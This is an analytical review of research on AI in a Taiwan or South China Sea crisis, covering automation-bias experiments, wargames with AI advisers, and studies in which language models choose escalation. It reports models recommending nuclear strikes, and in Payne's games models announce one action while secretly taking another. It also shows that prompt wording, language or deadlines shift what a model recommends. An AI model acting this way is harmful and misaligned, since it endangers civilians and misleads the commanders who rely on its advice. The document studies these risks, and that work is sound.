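Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, because participants could not check the advice by eye in the harder ones. That was a sensible way to test the bias, but an officer trying to work out whether a Chinese exercise is cover for an attack is in a situation more like the harder rounds. The officer cannot see Beijing's intention, which would settle the question.

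The gap is even wider for a commander choosing between plans. A silhouette is either friendly or not, but whether a program's recommendation to send a carrier towards Taiwan is good depends partly on how China responds, and there is no guide to check it against. The commander may never find out whether the other plan would have been better. It is therefore hard to define over-reliance on such a program, let alone measure it.

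The participants also had to choose between friend and enemy, though in a crisis the best answer may be that nobody knows yet. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people became less willing to admit ignorance once they had AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and they could earn money for accuracy. Money did make them withhold judgement more often, and they asked for the AI's advice less when they had the choice. This is worrying in an ambiguous build-up, where admitting uncertainty might keep leaders from taking a visible precaution too soon.

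The evidence is mixed on whether higher stakes would make officers more careful than students playing for course credit. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more to lose took longer to decide but tended to defer more to wrong advice, though not to a statistically significant degree. Nobody has run the aircraft task with stakes anywhere near those of firing at a Chinese ship.

The aircraft experiments tested only whether people followed bad advice. They could not test errors of omission, in which people do nothing because the machine raised no alarm, because participants who got no advice couldn't revise their answers. With a system like Maven, whose yellow boxes mark only what the software has found, errors of omission may be more common than following bad advice.

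The participants also worked alone, whereas an officer works under procedures and superiors. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organization could order its staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who obeyed would rely on the software too much without being biased. In the strike on the school in Minab, commanders under pressure to produce targets overrode a warning in their own database. An experiment that shows one person a picture of an aircraft could not reproduce those conditions.

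### Why a better system can be harder to supervise

People tend to check a machine less when it has rarely been wrong. Someone who has watched a program identify 500 ships correctly has little reason to look closely at the next one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

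Armed forces may still be better off with more accurate software, because it can let fewer mistakes through even if its users catch a smaller share of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one program labels 90 per cent of ships correctly and its wary users catch 60 per cent of the mistakes. Out of 1,000 ships, 100 get a wrong label and 40 of the mistakes get through. A second program is right 99 per cent of the time, and its trusting users catch only 10 per cent of the mistakes. Out of 1,000 ships, 10 get a wrong label and nine of the mistakes get through.

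The advantage disappears if the better program is used in unfamiliar waters and its accuracy falls to 70 per cent, a smaller drop than Maven's in the Philippines. It would then mislabel 300 ships. If its users still caught only 10 per cent of the mistakes, they would miss 270, while wary users would miss 120. The users would presumably become warier in time, but perhaps not until after the first days of a crisis.

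The West Point experiment could not have detected a habit of trust that builds up over months of routine work. The advice participants received was right only about half the time, and they did not learn during the timed rounds whether it had been right. The whole survey took a median of 12 minutes, and detecting such a habit would require a much longer experiment.

### Training and screen design

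The nine-country study suggests that teaching people a little about AI could increase overreliance instead of reducing it. If reliance does rise with knowledge before it falls, a short introductory course might take cautious users to the point where reliance peaks. This is a guess, because the study compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course. It is still a reason to worry about Maven's many new users, who may know the software well enough to operate it without knowing where it fails.

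Skill at the task seems to help, but only modestly. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with ordinary online workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and came without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and the online workers 75.5 per cent, a significant difference. An experienced naval analyst might likewise resist bad advice more often than a novice but still follow much of it.

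Explanations are a popular remedy, and they did remove the Israeli soldiers' reluctance to use the software, but that was an improvement only if the software was right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely on predictions more, but much of the increase came when the prediction was wrong, and their decisions became no more accurate overall. A fluent explanation can make a mistake more convincing, which is a particular danger with language models because they can produce one for almost any recommendation. A satellite picture with its date and source gives an officer evidence to check, which a paragraph of reasoning may not.

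Kahn and colleagues cite a review of research on explanations and automation bias, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the AI's output and verify it independently. One way to do this is to have officers record their own judgement before they see the software's, as the cadets did, but this can be slower. The emergency-medicine study describes an experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when the AI's advice came first. A commander who needed answers quickly would therefore have a good reason to drop this safeguard.

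## Wargames in which people decide with AI

The aircraft experiments tested people working alone, each with a picture and a few seconds to decide. In a wargame, a group takes on roles in an invented crisis, makes decisions under agreed rules and then deals with the consequences. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, uses roughly this definition for the games she designs. In an interview published by the institution, she adds that people have also used "wargame" for board games, video games and discussions around a table.

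### What a wargame can show

Researchers use games to study nuclear crises because they have no nuclear war between states to observe. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks argues that players bring professional beliefs and attitudes to risk that might never come up in an interview. If organizers run a game only once or twice, much of its value lies in showing how the players reach their decisions.

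A game's result is a poor guide to how likely that result is in a real crisis. If 10 of 20 groups end up at war, that doesn't mean the real chance of war is 50 per cent, because the organizers picked a crisis that would force hard choices and wrote most of the events. Games are more useful for finding problems that planners have overlooked. In 1964, some of the most senior officials in the Johnson administration played two games about Vietnam, which suggested that gradual escalation would be slow, expensive and not very effective. The officials later recommended it anyway, which Schneider calls a puzzle for scholars.

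Most Pentagon games take place once, or once a year, but Schneider repeats hers with different groups to see whether a pattern holds. Her earlier series on cyberattacks and nuclear command had 580 players in about 115 teams over three years. She concluded that cyber operations were dangerous mainly because they gave players unjustified confidence, and that they didn't create the fear and uncertainty one might expect.

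### An AI adviser in a blockade

The Carnegie Endowment's workshop on a Chinese blockade of Taiwan was closer to a structured discussion than to a game in Schneider's sense. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) explain in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* that experts on technology and the region worked through the crisis as members of the president's National Security Council might. Their advisers included an imaginary AI that could propose military actions and describe the likely consequences.

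Chivvis and Kavanagh expected such a system to save time by summarizing information faster than people can and by finding trends they might miss. But when the experts were offered the assistant, they immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did, and to compare its advice with that of the people in the room. The group had to weigh the AI's advice along with everyone else's, and somebody had to check the extra material it produced.

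In the workshop, the AI shortened the processing of information but lengthened deliberation. Suppose staff need four hours to draft options and the AI needs ten minutes. If officials then spend three hours questioning the AI's draft, they save only 50 minutes. If they already know the system well and need only half an hour for questions, they save three hours and 20 minutes. Some of the delay in the workshop may have arisen because the system was new to the participants. Chivvis and Kavanagh think prior experience and training could determine whether AI helps at all. Experience would save the most time if officials stopped questioning the AI altogether, but they would then also skip the questions that would have exposed a mistake.

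Some delays came from sources other than the assistant. The experts considered a fake video of Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. Officials who suspected it was fake would still have to confirm that, and members of Congress might demand a tougher response in the meantime. In another variation, American intelligence indicated that China had let an AI make decisions without human involvement. The experts found it very hard to judge what Beijing intended, since an aggressive move might be a deliberate choice, a feature of the software or a malfunction.

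Chivvis and Kavanagh worry that officials would tend to treat such a move as intentional. They cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg, in which participants were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved. If Chinese leaders reacted the same way, an American message blaming software for a deadly accident could make retaliation more likely.

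The experts also thought that a slower decision is not always worse. An AI that challenged the group's favourite plan would take up time but might prevent groupthink. But an AI could also cause groupthink if everyone deferred to it, and one expert compared having it in the room to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh give no timings and don't say how many experts took part, so their account is best read as a list of plausible problems.

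### The Hoover game, in which the AI always misfires

Schneider's team at Hoover has run a much larger and more structured game about AI in a crisis over Taiwan, the *AI GONE AWRY Game* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas). Its archive record dates it from August 2023 to November 2024. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) analyses the decisions of 214 players in 48 teams, with backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence or academia.

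The teams played deputy cabinet officials and military leaders advising the US president. In the scenario, Chinese fighters and militia boats are harassing an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. A destroyer has broken down, and the militia has fired light weapons at a helicopter carrying more security personnel to the ship. The carrier group's commander asks for permission to use a new AI system that links all the ships' defences, tells friend from foe and prioritises targets. It can fire by itself or wait for a person to approve each shot.

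The organizers gave players good reasons to let the AI system fire without human approval. *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), the Hoover Institution's briefing for players, said that crews could no longer respond fast enough with the existing defences and that full autonomy would make the ships 25 to 30 per cent more effective in combat. At that rate, a group of ships that could deal with 20 attackers when people approved each shot could deal with 25 or 26 when they didn't. In the game, the president's first priority was to protect American lives, and avoiding escalation came third.

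The organizers told each team that the system had assessed threats correctly in tests either 70 to 85 per cent or 95 to 99 per cent of the time. They also varied how well the crew had trained with it. Neither difference had a statistically significant effect on what the teams chose. In the interview, Schneider summarized the preliminary results as "people don't trust the AI". Players wanted some human control even if it made the ships less effective, but they didn't want people to work without the system.

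Players treated a system that was right 95 per cent of the time much like one that was right 70 per cent of the time, and those who expected many encounters had good reason to keep control in both cases. The second half of the scenario begins after three days and "hundreds of incidents". If there were 300, the first system would misjudge 15 of them and the second 90. Even 15 mistakes would be far too many when a single wrong shot could start a war.

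The game could also have been too small to detect a real difference. Only about 24 of the 48 teams saw each accuracy range. If 12 of the 24 teams with the less accurate system had chosen some option, roughly 19 of the other 24 would have had to choose it for the difference to be statistically significant.

In the second half, the president has authorized the system regardless of the team's advice, and it opens fire on militia boats and kills Chinese fishermen. Some teams then learned that China was asserting control over the sea and airspace around Taiwan. Others learned that China had condemned the attack but withdrawn its boats and called for calm. This difference did affect teams' choices. The comparison somewhat unfairly favours politics over technology, because news of a Chinese claim to Taiwan's airspace is far more dramatic than a percentage in a briefing.

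Lamparth and colleagues report that 94 per cent of teams that had acted aggressively in the first half acted aggressively in the second, compared with 65 per cent of those that had chosen de-escalatory actions. The researchers' list of aggressive actions is broad and includes gathering foreign intelligence, trying to preserve the status quo, and letting people choose the targets and do the firing. The figures suggest that cautious teams tended to stay more cautious, but they are weak evidence of how close any team came to war.

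### Americans as Chinese generals

A later version reversed the roles, with players acting as the vice-chairs of China's Central Military Commission and advising Xi Jinping. In the Vox article *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing it in Washington in the autumn of 2025 with a bipartisan group of political staffers and China specialists. The AI system had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat, and it might save ships by reacting a few seconds sooner. After a tense discussion, Keating's group decided to use it but required a person to give the final order to fire. All the other groups also kept a person in the loop, and none changed its decision as the crisis got worse.

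A few days later in the scenario, the system fired on an American vessel and killed some people on board. Keating comments that the group's caution had not been enough. But if this version followed the same rule as the earlier one, the accident would have happened whatever the players recommended. The game can show how people respond to a misfire, but not how often a system under human control would misfire or whether the players' safeguard would have worked.

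The players also decided only what to authorize. None of them had to act as the officer who sees a boat marked as hostile and has ten seconds to approve the shot. Even if a committee distrusts a system and puts a person in charge of it, that person may approve whatever it recommends. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down another friendly aircraft despite new safety rules. The Hoover result therefore doesn't contradict the evidence on automation bias, which concerns the officer at the screen.

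The players were wary of the AI system even though it was brand new, which fits poorly with Horowitz's expectation that people trust a technology too much when it is new. But their wariness may have had little to do with AI. Schneider has noticed that American players of all kinds, from students to senior officials, begin almost any game by gathering intelligence and playing for time, a habit she calls "the throat-clearing move". Teams decided about the AI in the first half of the game, and every team had it, so there was no group without AI for comparison. However, Keating's groups stayed cautious even after the crisis had escalated, which counts against this explanation.

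### RAND's game of machines at sea

Human control was much looser in an older game, which RAND described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had large numbers of autonomous weapons. China also had Laoshi, a central AI system that supported its commanders' decisions.

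A December 2020 article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organization, describes the game move by move. The United States first used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, but the carrier was so old-fashioned that this made little difference. American and Japanese ships then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their missile defences set to fire automatically, and China only watched.

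China next tried to blockade Japan, and its AI sent one destroyer to one port. The Americans could see no point in the blockade, and it failed. China then used submarines and drones to keep civilian ships in port, and an unmanned Japanese cargo ship sank. When American and Japanese forces began hunting the submarines, China shot down their unmanned aircraft. The American and Japanese forces responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleet, the fleet withdrew, and China declared victory. The Americans said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

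RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The sequence of moves suggests that misunderstanding contributed at least as much. The Americans could take as long as they liked over the one-ship blockade and still not understand its purpose. China may have thought that destroying unmanned ships and aircraft was a low-risk way to apply pressure, but it provoked an attack on a crewed submarine. Laoshi was fictional, so the odd order to blockade one port presumably came from people guessing how an AI would behave.

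RAND judged escalation less likely when people decide and machines fight, because people can pause and nobody dies when a drone is lost. In the game, the United States and Japan mostly fought this way, and China did the opposite. The Sasakawa article adds that the United States and Japan, the cautious side, lost the initiative and spent the game reacting to China. A government that feared the same outcome in a real crisis might loosen its controls on AI, even if it thought them wise.

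### Faster decisions or more to consider

Players had to consider how the rival's AI would interpret their moves. In the 2023 CSIS games, players wanted more surveillance of the rival, though they knew its software might mistake the extra flights for preparations to attack. They were also willing to slow their own operations to gain time for diplomacy. Players who didn't know how much AI the rival had seemed to probe more. They chose responses at the third of six levels of severity 60 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for those who knew. That difference could be due to chance, because the average severity of the two groups' responses did not differ significantly.

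| Exercise | What the AI did | Effect on pace | What players had to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie | Advised officials | Questions about the AI took time | Whether its advice and the incoming videos were sound |
| Hoover | Aimed ships' weapons | Players chose the slower setting | How much to let it do |
| CSIS | Supported the rival's decisions | Players sought to slow the crisis | How it would read their moves |
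| RAND | Directed Chinese forces and ran weapons on both sides | Machine speed contributed to escalation | Why the other side had acted |

In three of the four exercises, AI gave people more to think about, and there is no sign that it made them decide faster. The exception is RAND's game, where machines made the fast decisions. This fits the idea that speed becomes dangerous once people have delegated the decision. But none of the organizers has published a comparison of how long teams took with and without AI, so the pattern is based on what players said and chose.

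The settings also favoured slow decisions. Hoover's teams planned for the coming week, and Keating's group deliberated in a comfortable conference room. In a real crisis, an admiral might demand an answer before the next boat came within range.

All the AI was also invented, so players had never seen it be right. An official who had used Maven every day for two years might ask fewer questions than the Carnegie experts did. No public game about Taiwan or the South China Sea in 2025 or 2026 appears to have given players a working decision support system to use under a deadline. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) used a real language model in a simulated Taiwan crisis, but the model ran a separate committee and did not advise the human committee.

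Players' expectations could have pushed the results in the same direction. People playing a game about a new AI weapon may well suspect that it will go wrong, and Hoover told them in its briefing that nobody had used the system in a crisis before. The full script, including the misfire, had also been public for more than a year by the autumn of 2025.

The evidence is weakest on how Chinese leaders would behave. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leans towards an American point of view, and Keating's "generals" were Americans guessing what Chinese officers would do. Nationality can matter a great deal. When Schneider ran one of her nuclear games in South America, military officers were more likely than NATO players to attack the other side's nuclear forces early. She suggests this is because NATO officers have had fifty years of discussion about nuclear stability. Chinese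 officers have been educated differently from both groups, and their fear of being blamed could influence their decisions in either direction.

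## Simulations in which language models decide

Most researchers have put a language model in a leader's place and recorded what it chooses, which is easier than watching an official use one under a deadline. With fielded tools, however, a person makes the decision. The language models inside Maven, for example, answer questions and propose plans for an officer to decide on.

The results still matter because whoever drafts the options influences the choice. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to draft operation plans with language models and test them in automated wargames. The Pentagon planned to introduce it first at Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. If an officer asks such a tool for three responses to a blockade and all three involve force, the admiral may never see an option that avoids it. A tool that leans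 against force might leave out a show of force that would have deterred an attack.

### Models and people in the same Taiwan crisis

Lamparth and colleagues gave the Hoover game about a misfiring AI weapon to three OpenAI models and to 48 teams of people. Each model read the briefing and a description of six players, wrote the discussion those players might have had, and then picked the team's actions. The researchers ran 80 games with each model.

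Of the 21 actions on the menu, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the human teams did. GPT-4 matched the teams on ten actions and GPT-4o on nine. This count gives firing on a boat the same weight as gathering intelligence. GPT-3.5, which matched the teams on the most actions, was also more likely than the two newer models to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon work fully automatically.

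The models weren't uniformly more aggressive than people. In the first half of the game, all three were more likely than the human teams to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o used the AI weapon more than people did, but only to aim.

The models' choices also depended on whether the briefing included the president's orders, which ranked American lives first and avoiding escalation third. With these orders, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 held fire less often. A human staff would also respond to such orders, but the three models did so to different degrees.

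The simulated players rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing all of them as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the team's actions. That is a serious weakness if an intelligence staff wants a model to imitate a particular Chinese leader.

GPT-4 seems to have been less aggressive than the human players in the George Mason University game, which adapted the same Hoover scenario. In December 2023, a committee of people and a committee played by GPT-4 separately managed the crisis against a China team of the organizers' staff. Jaffer and Jones report that the people threatened force, launched cyberattacks and escorted merchant ships through the strait, while GPT-4 mostly proposed high-level talks and defensive measures. The China team attacked the Taiwanese-held islands of Kinmen and Matsu when it played against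 GPT-4 and backed down when it played against the people.

The game suggests that restraint can carry risks too, which studies that count only escalatory choices can't detect. It is weaker evidence that a cautious machine invites attack, because it was only one game, the China team was American, and the organizers had not fully separated that team from the human committee's meetings. GPT-4 also looked cautious in comparison with a single, rather forceful group of people, whereas Lamparth and colleagues compared it with 48 groups. Late in the game, after a Chinese build-up, GPT-4 did signal that it might escalate.

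A third study, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), compared six newer models with students at US universities in four simulations, one of them about Taiwan and the US-China trade war. Across the simulations, the models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round, but 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so choosing at random would have matched the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

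Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people diverge as a crisis becomes more complicated. A simpler explanation is that the students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, while a model following the published prompt would have made its choices for both rounds at once, without knowing what anyone else had done in the first.

### The early alarm and an attempt to calm it

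Much of the worry about language models in crises goes back to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024). In each of its simulations, a single model played all eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and began the simulations with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. Every model escalated at first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) adds that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear escalation was rare.

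The scoring makes those outliers count heavily. A move towards peace scored as low as −2 and a nuclear attack scored 60, so it would take at least 30 peace moves to cancel one attack. That is a defensible way to weigh the harm, but a few terrible runs can produce a high average. GPT-4-Base, the model that escalated most, had not gone through the usual training that rewards answers people rate highly, so it is a poor guide to the finished products that armed forces buy.

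In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) asked whether ordinary users could reduce the escalation. They reran the version without an initial crisis ten times for each change they tried, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Short summary of research on escalation | not stated | 8% |
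| Ask the model to weigh its goals against the risks first | 4.61 | 28% |
| Make its word choices much less random | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask it to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

Without any changes, the model averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per country per run, or about six in total across eight countries and ten runs. When it had to write down ideas for de-escalation before acting, it took no nuclear actions.

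Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They show that the tendency to escalate isn't fixed, at least in this one model. But if an extra instruction of fewer than 50 words can make a model less aggressive, a different one could presumably make it more aggressive, and in a crisis an impatient commander's staff might write the instructions. They also didn't measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals, and in the George Mason game the calmer side was attacked.

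### One "escalate" in 720 decisions

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (2025), Kenneth Payne of King's College London found that language models hardly ever escalated. He gave five models a maritime crisis, a border dispute and a trade dispute, and let them negotiate, match the opponent or escalate. The three options had the same expected value, but escalating was the riskiest. The models escalated in one of 720 usable decisions in English, and in 12 of 245 in a French version of the border dispute.

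The wording had a much larger effect on the choice between negotiating and matching. The models matched the opponent 75 per cent of the time when the maritime crisis was described as a matter of avoiding losses, and 45 per cent of the time when it was described as a matter of making gains. People also tend to take more risks to avoid a loss, so the models may have learned this tendency from human writing. A staff officer could therefore change a tool's recommendation by writing that the navy is "losing control of the strait", even if no ships have moved.

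The options may help explain why escalation was so rare. A model could be firm by matching the opponent, without choosing the riskiest option. Each decision also stood alone, so none was followed by an opponent's reply.

### Nuclear crises with a last turn

The models in Payne's next study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), did have to deal with their opponents' replies, and they escalated much further. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led fictional nuclear powers against each other in 21 games. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

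In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use (battlefield strikes) or higher. Some of the higher levels are threats, so some of these games may not have included a nuclear explosion. After a move at any nuclear level, including an alert, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

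GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a scenario had a deadline. It was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models when there was no deadline, but won six out of eight when there was one. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear strike on the 19th. The simulation occasionally made a move more extreme by accident, and it turned this strike into all-out war.

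The deadline was set in turns rather than minutes, though, and nothing suggests that a model had less time to reason on the last turn than on the first. The difference was that it had no later turn in which to recover or be punished by its opponent. Payne also acknowledges that the scenarios differed in their stories as well as their deadlines. For example, the scenario about a government fighting for survival had a deadline and the one about an alliance dispute didn't, so the story may explain part of the change.

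The result is relevant to a leader who thinks the last chance to act is about to pass, as Beijing might if Taiwan were about to receive new weapons. It suggests that planning tools should also be tested in exercises with deadlines, because adding a deadline to the input could change what they propose. It doesn't show what happens when an officer has three minutes to think instead of ten.

### The same question, asked five times

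*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models far more systematically, but did not have them play against each other. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied the country in charge and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

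In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. ERNIE and GLM, both Chinese models, chose to threaten or use nuclear force 8 per cent and 23 per cent of the time, respectively. Nearly all of these choices were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent of these prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time and left the models' randomness fairly high, so a more tightly controlled tool might be more consistent. An officer who asked only once could not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

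Changing the country that the models advised had a larger effect than adding sentences about a threat to the nation's survival and a possible nuclear strike. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, the lowest rate for any country. The added sentences raised the rate by at most eight percentage points.

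An earlier test by some of the same researchers seems to contradict this. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) found that seven older models often gave the United States and Britain more escalatory advice than China and Russia. But that test covered attacks, blockades and declarations of war in general. A model could plausibly associate the United States with frequent conventional force and still rarely advise it to make nuclear threats.

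Such differences aren't necessarily bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the answers given for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. If American analysts asked a model what Beijing would do over Taiwan, the model might predict that Beijing would follow its official policy, when the analysts needed to know whether it would.

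### Thinking in Japanese

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) varied only the language of the prompt. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The prompt told them that their leaders expected to win and didn't mention civilians or morality.

When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93 per cent of the English runs and 17 per cent of the Japanese ones. When its side was already winning, it did so in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, usually launched whatever the language.

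Much of the effect seems to come from the language the model reasons in. In a separate test of the winning position, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Claude Sonnet which language to think in. It launched 93 per cent of the time when told to think in English and 37 per cent when told to think in Japanese. The English figure is odd, because the model had launched only 40 per cent of the time without any such instruction.

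Using languages other than English didn't reliably make models more careful. When already winning, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched 53 per cent of the time in English, 13 per cent in Japanese and every time in French and Portuguese. Touchent didn't test Chinese, so the study can't show whether a PLA officer and an American officer would get different advice from the same model. The results still give both armed forces a reason to test their tools in the language their staff will use.

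### Why the findings conflict

All three of the 2026 studies about nuclear weapons included GPT-5.2, and it behaved quite differently in each, so the disagreements between studies don't seem to be simply a result of newer models escalating less than early ones.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 faced | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One choice among five actions | Under 2% of answers |
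| Payne, no deadline | A long crisis with a nuclear rival | 17% of games* |
| Payne, deadline | A crisis with a known last turn | Every game* |
| Touchent | A last move against a helpless opponent | 93–100% of runs |

*Reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher, which includes some threats.

Part of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. Even if each choice had only an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it at least once. That is still well below the 95 per cent in Payne's games, where each side was also reacting to the other's escalation.

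The rest probably comes from the set-up. Touchent's game made launching the surest way to win and removed any risk of retaliation. Payne's scenarios sometimes told a model that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited that line as a reason to press its advantage. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) covers models that wrote their own answers to a military crisis instead of picking from a menu. Even rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could alter the answers more than the models' built-in randomness did.

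The choice of model also matters, including for the kind of work Maven does. In Drinkall's 90 simulated conflicts, Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per conflict and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. If the Pentagon replaces Claude in Maven, the software may tend to propose different targets and plans, and the Pentagon could not learn how they would differ from tests of Claude alone.

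### Time pressure and advice to people

None of these studies measured what happens when people have less time to decide, and no public study seems to have done so with a language model advising on a military crisis. Payne's study comes closest because it set deadlines, but these limited the number of moves and applied to language models, not people.

The discussion after the George Mason game is the closest thing to evidence about AI advice. GPT-4 had suggested evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a campaign to win public support, none of which the human committee had considered. The committee members said they would probably have considered such ideas, and often adopted them, if their staff or an AI assistant had raised them. That is encouraging, but they said it after the game, when nobody was waiting for a decision. GPT-4 also ignored some of the organizers' questions, and in a real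 crisis someone would have had to notice the missing answers and ask again.

Jensen and colleagues leave the effect on human decisions to future research. A useful experiment would show officers an ambiguous Chinese exercise and give some of them a model's proposals, varying how many minutes they had and whether the model leaned towards force or restraint. Suppose officers without a model choose a forceful response 10 per cent of the time, and the model that leans towards force proposes one 30 per cent of the time. If officers who see its proposals choose force 12 per cent of the time, its leaning hardly matters. If they do so 12 per cent of the time with an hour to decide but 25 per cent with five minutes, its leaning has more influence when officers have less time to question it.
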